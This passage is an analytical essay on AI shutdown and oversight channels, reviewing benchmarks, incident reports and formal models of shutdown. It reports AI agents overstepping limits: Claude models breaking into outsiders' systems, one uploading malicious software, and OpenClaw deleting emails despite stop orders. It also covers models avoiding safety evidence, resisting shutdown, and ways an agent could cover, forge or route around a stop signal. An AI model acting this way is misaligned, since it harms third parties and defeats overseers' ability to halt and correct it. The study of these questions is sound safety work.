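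Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, disagreed. He used "instruction following" to mean respect for a chain of command, which settles whose instructions take precedence, not obedience to instructions that nobody has given yet. He expected obedient assistants to have common sense, and doubted that one would take a request for coffee as a reason to kill the person who might interrupt it. Herd answered that a system able to reason at length will understand common sense but won't necessarily use it to guide its reasoning.

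Barak's reply is most convincing against violent interpretations. An assistant could also cut itself off in milder ways, such as by not checking its messages until it has finished the job. Common sense is less likely to prevent this, since sensible people do it too, like the man who left his colleague's message until Monday.

As a fix, Herd proposed making openness to future instructions the agent's first priority and the current task its second. But an agent that has been shut down can't follow its next instruction, so he suggested a ranking in which the agent shuts down if told to, otherwise stays open to new instructions, and only then pursues its task. He called this a clumsy hack, but thought developers might well try it, since current models can already rank several goals fairly well.

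Part of the disagreement depends on how developers score training episodes. Suppose a user asks for a report, then asks for a table instead while the model is halfway through. If the grader scores the work against the latest request, a model that reads the second message will score higher than one that doesn't, and training will favour reading it. If the grader checks only for the report, reading the message and complying will lower the score. Training could then teach a model to check its messages less often, even if the model never reasons that new instructions might stop it from finishing.

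## Do current AI systems avoid evidence that could stop them?

Training could in principle teach a language model to avoid evidence that could stop it, but there is only limited evidence that current models have learned this. Models often leave safety evidence unread, but in most of the cases researchers have examined, inattention or the effort of looking explains this at least as well as avoidance does. The main exception is OpenAI's o3, which looked much less often when a finding could cancel its project.

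### Inspect or launch

In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave four models a series of decisions about launching an AI system. In one, the model plays a clinical director who is about to introduce an emergency triage assistant. It can inspect safety evidence first or launch immediately. A successful launch earns 100 points, a launch that later fails loses 150, and a delay or cancellation earns nothing. Inspecting the evidence reveals a problem, and the model then chooses whether to halt, launch anyway, or launch with a partial fix.

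The 900 scenarios combine five fields of work, three stated probabilities of a problem (10%, 40% and 70%), four levels of severity, five conditions for looking at the evidence and three ways of presenting it. The mildest problem is a documentation error that affects nobody, and the worst is a bias against a protected group. In four of the conditions, the system loses 0, 10, 30 or 60 points for looking. In the fifth, asking for the evidence triggers a mandatory review that may cancel the project.

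When the prompt offered a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and o3 in 48.3%. When the models found a problem that called for a halt, both Claude models halted every time, GPT-5.5 in 94% of cases and o3 in 88%. So o3 usually stopped when it found a serious problem, but in more than half of runs it launched without checking for one. Rabin's agent with a moral constraint shows the same gap between acting on bad news and looking for it.

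Tafveez treats looking and caution as separate traits, partly because Opus looked most often but halted in only 53% of the runs in which it looked. That figure is weak support because Opus looked at nearly everything, and only about half of the scenarios contained a problem that called for a halt.

### How often would a points-maximiser look?

Suppose every problem makes the launch fail unless the model halts. If p is the probability of a problem, launching without looking has an expected value of 100(1 − p) − 150p. Looking first has an expected value of 100(1 − p), because the model can halt when it finds a problem. If looking carries no penalty, it therefore adds 150p.

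| Chance of a problem | Launch without looking | Look first, at no cost | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 | 90 | 15 |
| 40% | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 70% | −75 | 30 | 105 |

An agent that wanted only points would always look when looking didn't reduce its score. At any of these risk levels, it would give up 10 points to look. It would give up 30 points only when the risk was at least 40%, and 60 points only when the risk was 70%. Across the four amounts (0, 10, 30 and 60 points), it would look half the time when the risk was 10% and every time when the risk was 70%, a rise of 50 percentage points.

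The models responded much less to risk. Between the lowest and highest risk, inspection rose from 60% to 74% for GPT-5.5, from 60% to 81% for Sonnet and from 40% to 53% for o3. o3 inspected slightly less often at 70% risk than at 40% risk. Opus stayed near 100% throughout, so it sometimes gave up 60 points for an inspection worth at most 15.

This comparison makes the models look worse than they should, because a documentation error is unlikely to make a launch fail. Let f be the chance that a problem causes failure if the model launches anyway. Launching with a known problem is worth 100 − 250f, which is positive whenever f is below 40%. The model would then launch whatever it found, so inspecting would be worth nothing. If the two more serious kinds of problem always caused failure and the two milder kinds never did, the ideal rise in paid inspection would be about 25 points. The observed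 rises of 13 to 21 points are not far below that.

The models' strong response to severity also makes sense on this view. o3 inspected in 15% of runs when problems were negligible and in 89% when they were severe. Tafveez found better evidence of a weak grasp of probability by editing scenarios that a model had skipped. When he raised the stated risk to 70%, Sonnet mentioned the change in at least 92% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

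### When a finding brings a duty

In a second experiment, Tafveez used 50 scenarios to distinguish the burden of looking for information from the consequences of having it. In some prompts, the model could use what it found however it liked. In others, it would have to deal with any problem before launch, which might delay or cancel the project.

| Model | Free, no duty | Free, duty that may cancel the project | 60 points, no duty |
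|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 32% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 18% |

Deducting 60 points for inspecting had the largest effect. Most of that effect is ordinary rational ignorance, since inspecting is worth more than 60 points only if the risk is above 40% and the problem is serious. The duty mainly affected o3. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the sentence about delay or cancellation, inspection rates rose back to 86% for o3 and 96% for Sonnet.

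Tafveez concludes that the threat to the payoff deterred the models but the duty itself mostly did not, and he takes this as evidence against strategic ignorance. The result does count against the kind found in some experiments on people, in which knowing makes a selfish choice harder to excuse. But an agent can also stay ignorant purely to protect its payoff. A model that turns down a free look because a finding might cancel its project is avoiding a constraining signal, as the drilled workshop operator does when she covers her lamp. On this reading, o3's drop from 86% to 40% is the study's clearest sign of avoidance.

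If any finding forces a cancellation, looking for problems changes the model's expected score by p(250f − 100), where p is the chance of a problem and f is the share of problems that would cause failure. At a 40% risk, looking gains 60 points if every problem is fatal and loses 40 if none is. Not looking gives a higher expected score only if fewer than 40% of problems would cause failure, and in that case launching despite a known problem would also score better on average than cancelling. The published rates pool mild and serious problems, so it isn't clear whether o3 avoided looking in the cases where that would have raised its expected score.

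Other results don't fit avoidance well. In the main benchmark, GPT-5.5 and both Claude models nearly always inspected when just asking for the report could lead to cancellation, which is a more direct threat to the payoff. And when inspecting meant losing 60 points, adding the duty raised GPT-5.5's inspection rate from 33% to 55% and Opus's from 72% to 96%. Tafveez suggests that mentioning obligations may make an inspection seem like part of the procedure.

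The models' explanations don't settle whether they avoid evidence that could stop them. An AI classifier labelled 99% or more of the explanations for skipping as cost-benefit reasoning and none as strategic ignorance. However, it used the second label only if the model described not knowing as useful in itself. In most of the main benchmark, a finding imposed no duty, so the models had little to gain from not knowing. The explanations also left out factors that affected decisions. In selected cases that a model had skipped, presenting scattered background records as a possible report changed 48% to 80% of decisions, but the models mentioned the new presentation in only 20% to 68% of their new explanations.

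Each decision took a single turn, and the prompt set out the payoffs and explicitly offered the inspection. A model working on a long task has to notice for itself that there is something to check. Tafveez also picked some of the 50 scenarios because models had tended to skip the inspection in them, so the 40% for o3 isn't an estimate of how often it would decline to inspect in other situations.

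### Overlooking useful information

Agents also ignore information that could only help them. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions inside three standard tests for AI agents. In two, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In the third, AppWorld, a set of everyday chores such as managing email, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

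On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, the model gpt-oss-120b saw the help text in 97.5% of runs but used the command in 0.5%. Obvious labels didn't help. In a test on software repairs, the agent used a file in only 7% of runs, even though the filename identified it as the solution to that specific task and included an instruction to read it first.

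Engländer and colleagues had another model classify the agents' reasoning after they had seen a solution and not used it, to check whether they suspected a trap or thought that using the answer would be cheating. The classifier found no case of suspicion, and the agent said it preferred its own approach in at most 5% of these runs. In half to nearly all of them, depending on the model and the test, the agent never mentioned the solution in its reasoning.

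More reasoning made the agents more attentive. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. Asking it to reflect when the file first appeared raised this to 53%. If the agents had been avoiding the file deliberately, more reasoning would probably not have had this effect.

These were open-weight models, and stronger ones may notice more. Still, the results suggest how much an agent can miss without any motive to ignore it. An agent that ignores a safety warning in half of its runs may not have recognized that the warning matters.

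### Questions that Claude didn't ask

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which failing to check caused real damage. In four incidents, Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic attributed the break-ins to the models' false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and that their reading of the evidence was biased towards continuing.

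The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of output from the incident, they classified 79% as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion at only 1% of its steps, and it never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

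Clear evidence that the target was real would probably have stopped the upload. When researchers reran parts of the incident and added a line to say that the host was live on the public internet, the model no longer uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Weaker clues made the model more likely to say that the target might be real but didn't change its actions.

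The model therefore failed to seek a fact that would have constrained it, as an avoiding agent would. Other factors could also explain this. The model had been told that it was offline, and many of its training tasks really were simulations. It also tended to continue what it was already doing. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time three turns later, which looks more like fading attention than avoidance.

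One result suggests something closer to a motive. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* called the problem "motivated reasoning", while the September assessment uses the more neutral "biased reasoning". Anthropic found no sign that training rewarded the habit. Milder versions appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training.

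An unreleased research model did investigate, spending about 50,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) testing whether the internet was real, but it wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica. It judged 31% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw each item alone judged 66% that way. In reruns that allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty, it always quit within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone, which suggests that pressure to finish contributed to the attack.

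Claude Opus 4.7 is the clearest example of a system that did not check for evidence that could stop it. It identified its target as a real company, with nearly the same name as the fictional company in the exercise, and treated the attack as permitted. In reruns of key moments, its reasoning mentioned ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time. Yet such evidence did change its behaviour. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which it touched the site from 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

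This would probably not meet the legal test for willful blindness. When asked, Opus 4.7 put the chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise at 25% on average, well short of the high probability the test requires. Anthropic called the behavior recklessness, which fits better.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise but still caused concern. Claude Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for the older Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only when their reasoning described the environment as fake, which it was.

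### Stop messages that had no effect

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier experiments in which models from several companies sometimes acted to prevent their own shutdown. But resisting a shutdown that a model knows about is different from avoiding news of it.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, lost control of OpenClaw, an AI agent she had connected to her email. She had asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, she explained that her large inbox had triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier material to save space. The agent lost her instruction to wait in the process. Within three minutes she told it "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on.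 OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records that it deleted hundreds of emails and that she had to intervene physically.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent had arranged to miss Yue's messages. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told her that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to "stop" sent on its own. Her messages all contained other words, so the program may have treated them as ordinary conversation rather than as a command to stop.

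In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer finish the exercise, and tried to abort. The abort command didn't work because of an error in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it looked for other ways to reach the target, broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it ran out of tokens.

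## How can an oversight channel be built so that the agent keeps it open?

An oversight channel is the path by which an overseer's stop, correction or warning reaches an agent. OpenClaw and the early Claude Opus 4.6 apparently kept going because of software faults, which engineers can repair. An agent that gains by missing a stop is harder to fix because it has a reason to undo the repair. A designer can remove that reason by making the agent gain more from checking the channel or less from not checking it. Taneva and Wiseman found the same two remedies for senders of information. Most ways of applying either remedy give the agent a new incentive elsewhere.

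### Changing what it pays to look

Suppose the insured workshop operator is now a machine that must still halt whenever it sees the lamp lit. The table shows how changes to the channel affect its average earnings when it looks at the lamp and when it doesn't.

| Change to the channel | Running blind | Looking | Value of looking | What the agent could gain from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 6 | −1.6 | Covering the lamp |
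| It can run only after seeing a green light | 0 | 6 | +6 | Forging the green light |
| An audit catches one blind job in ten and fines it 20 | 5.6 | 6 | +0.4 | Seeming to have looked |
| The lamp never gives a false alarm | 7.6 | 8 | +0.4 | Nothing new |
| Any job run under a lit lamp scores −1, seen or not | 5.6 | 6 | +0.4 | Keeping the lamp from lighting |
| It receives 4 for each halt | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0 | Any saving from not looking |

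**Silence means stop.** If the machine needs a green light before each job, it earns nothing by looking away. But it would still earn 7.6 if it could produce the green light itself, so it would gain 1.6 by forging permission, as much as it previously gained by hiding a stop. This is an improvement if forging is harder than looking away, as it should be when only the overseer can issue a valid permission.

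The drawback is that every fault in the channel now halts sound work. If one green light in ten goes missing, the agent's expected payoff from looking falls from 6 to 5.4. Halting can also be dangerous. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how the law deals with halting machines, points out that an abrupt stop in a process plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent. In such a plant, silence from the channel should start an orderly shutdown instead of cutting the power.

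**Audits.** An audit makes looking worthwhile when the chance of detection times the fine exceeds 1.6. If auditors catch one blind job in ten, the fine must be above 16. If they also wrongly accuse 2% of agents that did look, looking lowers the chance of being fined by only eight percentage points, so the fine must be above 20. Audits also give the agent an incentive to satisfy whatever the auditors measure. If they check only that it opened a report, an agent that isn't forced to respond can open it and carry on as before.

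**Easier and more accurate signals.** Making the lamp easier to check can't help in the first row, where checking already takes no effort and still leaves the machine worse off. It helps when the gain from checking is small. Checking a lamp that never gives a false alarm gains the machine 0.4, so if the effort of checking lowered its payoff by 0.5, it would be better off not checking. But if sending warnings also takes the overseer no effort, she may send too many. The machine gains from checking only if the lamp gives false alarms on fewer than 5% of sound jobs.

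Tafveez found that o3 stopped looking at many free reports when a finding brought a duty that might cancel its project. A designer can penalize an agent for continuing after a stop signal whether or not it saw the signal, so it can't avoid the penalty by not looking. Strict liability works similarly, holding people responsible for harm regardless of fault. For example, a machine could lose a point for every job it runs while a stop lamp is lit. This requires a record of when the lamp was lit that the machine doesn't control. The machine is also better off whenever the lamp doesn't light, so it has a reason to influence whoever or whatever lights it.

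### Paying the agent to stop

The last row of the table is a simple case of utility indifference, which compensates an agent so that it expects the same utility whether or not it is told to stop. The compensation of 4 equals what the machine would have gained on average by running a job while the lamp was lit. The machine then has no reason to cover the lamp, but it also gains nothing by looking at it. If looking lowers its utility by 0.01, it will run the job without checking the lamp.

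The payment must also rise as sound jobs become more valuable. If the value of a sound job rises from 10 to 12, the machine earns 9.2 by running without looking and only 8.8 by looking, so it again gains by covering the lamp.

Soares and colleagues analyse a version that adjusts the payment automatically. In their shutdown model, let a₁ be the agent's first action, U_N its utility from the ordinary task, and U_S a utility that rewards shutting down. The agent gets U_N if it observes no press and U_S + f(a₁) if it observes one, where

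f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first term gives the agent the value it would have expected without a press. The second cancels the value it expects from shutting down. Whether or not there is a press, the agent expects E[U_N | no press; a₁], so it chooses its first action to maximise that quantity alone. This gives Theorem 4, which implies that the agent will never give up any task value to change the chance of a press.

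Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and a version that halts on command takes slightly longer to write. By Theorem 6, the agent will write the version that ignores the button, however little time it saves and however bad the result if someone presses it. Making a shutdown go worse lowers U_S, but f rises by the same amount, so the agent is indifferent. For the same reason, it wouldn't spend a minute repairing a broken stop receiver.

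The formula also rewards what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose the task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. If it builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the only cases without a press are heads, so it expects 10 even though the device doesn't make heads more likely.

The workshop machine would have a similar incentive. Every job that leaves the lamp dark is sound, so the formula credits the machine with 10 for each halt instead of 4. Looking is then worth 10 to the machine, so it will look. But it would prefer a kind of job that earns 11 once in a hundred tries and lights the lamp the other 99 times, because the formula would credit it with 11 for every halt.

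### Preparing for a stop without steering it

Causal indifference tries to avoid these problems by having the agent plan as if something unrelated to its own actions decided whether a stop request arrives. In the notation of Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, H = 0 is a request to shut down, H = 1 is no request, and "do" means that something outside the model sets the value. The agent maximises

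E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)],

where R_N is the reward for the task and R_S penalises any failure to shut down.

The agent now gains nothing from the device that presses the button on tails, because the coin is as likely to land tails as heads in the imagined case without a request. The agent will also write machinery software that obeys the button if the penalty for failing to shut down outweighs the extra work. It has a similar reason to keep its receiver working, because it would incur the penalty if it missed a request.

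Jessica Taylor described this approach in 2016 and found problems with it. In *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, she explains that the agent forms strange beliefs about how the button relates to what people intend and do. For example, it may plan for people who try to press the button, find that it won't go down, and resort to bombs.

Carey and Everitt ask what an agent must do for people to remain in control of its shutdown. They call it shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

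- **Obedience.** If a person requests shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down.
- **Vigilance.** The agent ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information she has, stopping would be better for her than letting it continue.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down would not leave people worse off than a neutral baseline.

An agent that obeys every order it hears but avoids hearing orders fails the first condition, obedience, which covers every request made, including those the agent doesn't receive. The vigilance condition concerns whether the person makes the request. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot trained to maximise conversation time, which might shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop. The caution condition rules out an agent that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that if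 an agent meets all three conditions, people can expect to do at least as well as the baseline.

Neither kind of indifference guarantees this. Utility indifference secures a weaker form of obedience if the agent can still obey no matter what it did first, every instruction has some chance of arriving, shutting down is always harmless, and indifferent agents leave people vigilant. Causal indifference requires only that some obedient policy exists and that causally indifferent agents are cautious and leave people vigilant.

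The weakest assumption is that the person is vigilant. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a person would prefer shutdown half the time, but the agent can earn extra reward by manipulating her, after which she may fail to ask for shutdown. Both kinds of agent manipulate her and then obey whatever she says. Her expected utility is −1/4, whereas shutting the agent down would have given her 0.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to all three conditions. It works whenever some policy satisfies them, but it requires a correct description of what the person wants. They acknowledge that a designer with such a description could build an agent to pursue those wants directly, which would make instructions largely unnecessary. They suggest looking for approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the overseer to help her stay vigilant.

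### Making a stop worth hearing

An agent has a better reason to listen to a stop command if being stopped gives it information it wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

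If she knows U and decides rationally, she will permit the action only when U is at least 0. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is then

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks U might be either above or below 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the theorem on the value of information uses the same reasoning. Her decision gives the robot information, as the warning lamp did for the first operator.

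*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If he asks, she will say yes 60% of the time, and the hotel will then be worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

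If Rob instead thinks the value lies between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. He should still ask, but he no longer gains much by it. A small chance that her answer doesn't reflect what she wants is then enough to change his decision:

| Rob's range for the hotel's value | Booking outright | Asking, if her answer is reliable | Error rate above which he books outright |
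|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

Human answers could be wrong because of a noisy line, a lie or self-deception, so some caution about them is sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But Neth objects that the off-switch game was meant to make robots defer even if their designers had misjudged what people want. Once answers can be wrong, deference depends on the robot's initial beliefs, which may be just as hard to get right.

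Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, Rob does slightly worse if he must follow them, but no worse if he hears them and then decides for himself. When free to decide, he would book the hotel even if she said no. An agent in the off-switch game can therefore have a reason to keep the channel open but no reason to obey. If designers force Rob to follow every answer, he again has a reason not to ask.

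The agent must also be uncertain about the right thing. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) highlights another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified themselves. If the agent can get the information it would gain from the overseer's decision elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what people want, and then decide. It therefore has most reason to keep the switch working when it can get that information only from the overseer's decision.

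### When the overseer sees only part of the picture

The human in the original game knows everything relevant to her decision. In Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, the person and her assistant share the same goal but have different information. In their main example, she wants to delete some files and knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows whether the code for deleting them is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives both of them the same payoff:

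| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, she should refuse if she has version 1.0 and agree if she has version 2.0, and they average 1. They average 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This is better because legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, where it is worth 3 but she would have refused it.

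So the assistant bypasses her in half the cases, although she is rational and they want the same thing. If it could also tell her which kind of code it had, it could ask every time and they would average 2. In general, Garber and colleagues show that an assistant able to report everything it observes can always defer without loss.

But more communication can also make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one message to a limited set changes the assistant from always deferring to almost never deferring. Giving the person more information can have a similar effect. In another version of the file example, the assistant always asks when she sees only the first digit of her system's version number. When she can see the full number, their average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant asks about only one of the two types of code.

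In these games, better information never lowers the best payoff the pair can achieve. An assistant that asks less is therefore a problem only if it doesn't fully share the person's goals, or if she doesn't play as the model assumes. If she ignores what she could infer from being asked, extra information can leave both worse off, which may give the assistant a reason to keep her less informed. The model also assumes that asking doesn't itself lower the payoff and that they interact only once.

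### Leaving the agent without a preference

A different approach is to build an agent that doesn't care when it stops. Thornley proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that this is impossible for a useful agent with complete preferences. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, so that the slightest improvement to either option would make the agent prefer it.

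Suppose the agent could have a long run that earns $2, a long run that earns $1, or a short run in which someone presses the button early. If it prefers the $2 run to the $1 run, it can't be indifferent between the short run and both long ones. If it is indifferent between the short run and the $1 run, it must prefer the $2 run to the short run. If it is indifferent between the short run and the $2 run, it must prefer the short run to the $1 run. A useful agent ranks many long runs, so it will have many preferences about when it stops, and these can give it a reason to prevent or cause a press.

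Thornley proposes giving up completeness. He points out that you might have no preference between a career as an accountant and one as a clown, and still have none if one paid a dollar more. He calls this a preferential gap. He would train agents to have such a gap between any two runs of different lengths, while still ranking runs of the same length by how well they go. Training would reward an agent less if it repeatedly chose runs of the same length, so that it learned to vary the length at random.

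An agent like this wouldn't give up anything to make an early stop more or less likely. Thornley therefore says that people should ensure that interfering with the button always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. The same reasoning suggests that the agent wouldn't give up anything to keep listening for a stop, so listening should be the default and should require no sacrifice. A small penalty for interfering would also help with the machine that receives 4 for each halt. If covering the lamp lowers its payoff by 0.1, running blind is worth 7.5 and looking is worth 7.6. But a preferential gap could survive small changes in what a job is worth, whereas the amount received for each halt would need adjusting each time.

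Thornley's version of the shutdown problem requires an agent neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing of its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement not to cause a press, because it may be good for an agent to encourage people to stop it if its actions would lead to catastrophe.

### An agent that wants to be stopped

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers making shutdown the agent's main goal and its task a secondary one. Such an agent would look for a stop signal instead of avoiding it. To get any work from it, designers would make shutdown too hard for an agent with ordinary abilities to bring about, but easy enough that one with dangerous abilities should switch itself off before doing anything else. Alternatively, they could promise to shut the agent down as a reward for doing its task reasonably well.

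Conitzer says this proposal would prevent dangerous AI only if several assumptions hold. For every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set must already be enough for the agent to shut itself down. Developers must test an agent with abilities between these two levels before building anything stronger. That agent must shut itself down at once, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. He calls these assumptions rather strong and sees the proposal as a failsafe to use alongside other methods.

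The agent now has an incentive to seek shutdown. It might neglect its task, or rearrange the world to make sure its shutdown succeeds. Soares and colleagues warn that if it can't reach the switch, it might do damage so that someone else will press it. Conitzer adds that people could come to depend on an agent that eventually finds a way to shut itself down.

Designers could instead give obeying a stop absolute priority over every other goal, without making the stop itself desirable. Perez reports a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary utility scale can't express the rule that an agent must never disobey a shutdown command, because the penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. But Soares and colleagues point out that an agent determined to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use valuable resources repeatedly checking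 that it could still shut down.

### Stops that don't pass through the agent

The overseer can also make the stop work whether or not the agent observes the signal. If she wires the workshop lamp to the power switch, the machine earns 6 whether or not it looks, so it gains nothing by covering its camera. But it would gain 1.6 per job by moving its work to a machine without a lamp, or to another agent that the switch doesn't control. Carey and Everitt allow for this by counting an agent as shut down only when any agents it has created have shut down too.

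Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators and then rely on its inability to do so. They compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. Thornley expects that denying capable agents every means of resistance would be difficult and would make them less useful, since they need tools to do their work. These are good reasons not to depend on external stops alone, but an external stop would still be useful if training had failed to give an agent the intended motives.

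The oversight channel also has to cover everything the agent is using. Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with one button, with an AI agent whose activity may be spread across models, cloud services and other software. Stopping the agent in one place may leave it running elsewhere. He proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop such a system at each place where it can be halted, and emergency powers for public authorities over the underlying infrastructure.

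Existing law covers only part of what an oversight channel needs. The EU's AI Act requires people to be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but Perez finds that it rarely gives enough detail about who may use the button or when. Of the 40 AI governance instruments he surveyed, seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may start again.

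A working stop button is also useless if nobody presses it. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. People walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Perez also had two language models classify records of harm involving AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, physical and agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means. For informational, economic and societal harms, the means often existed, but nobody had clear authority to use them.
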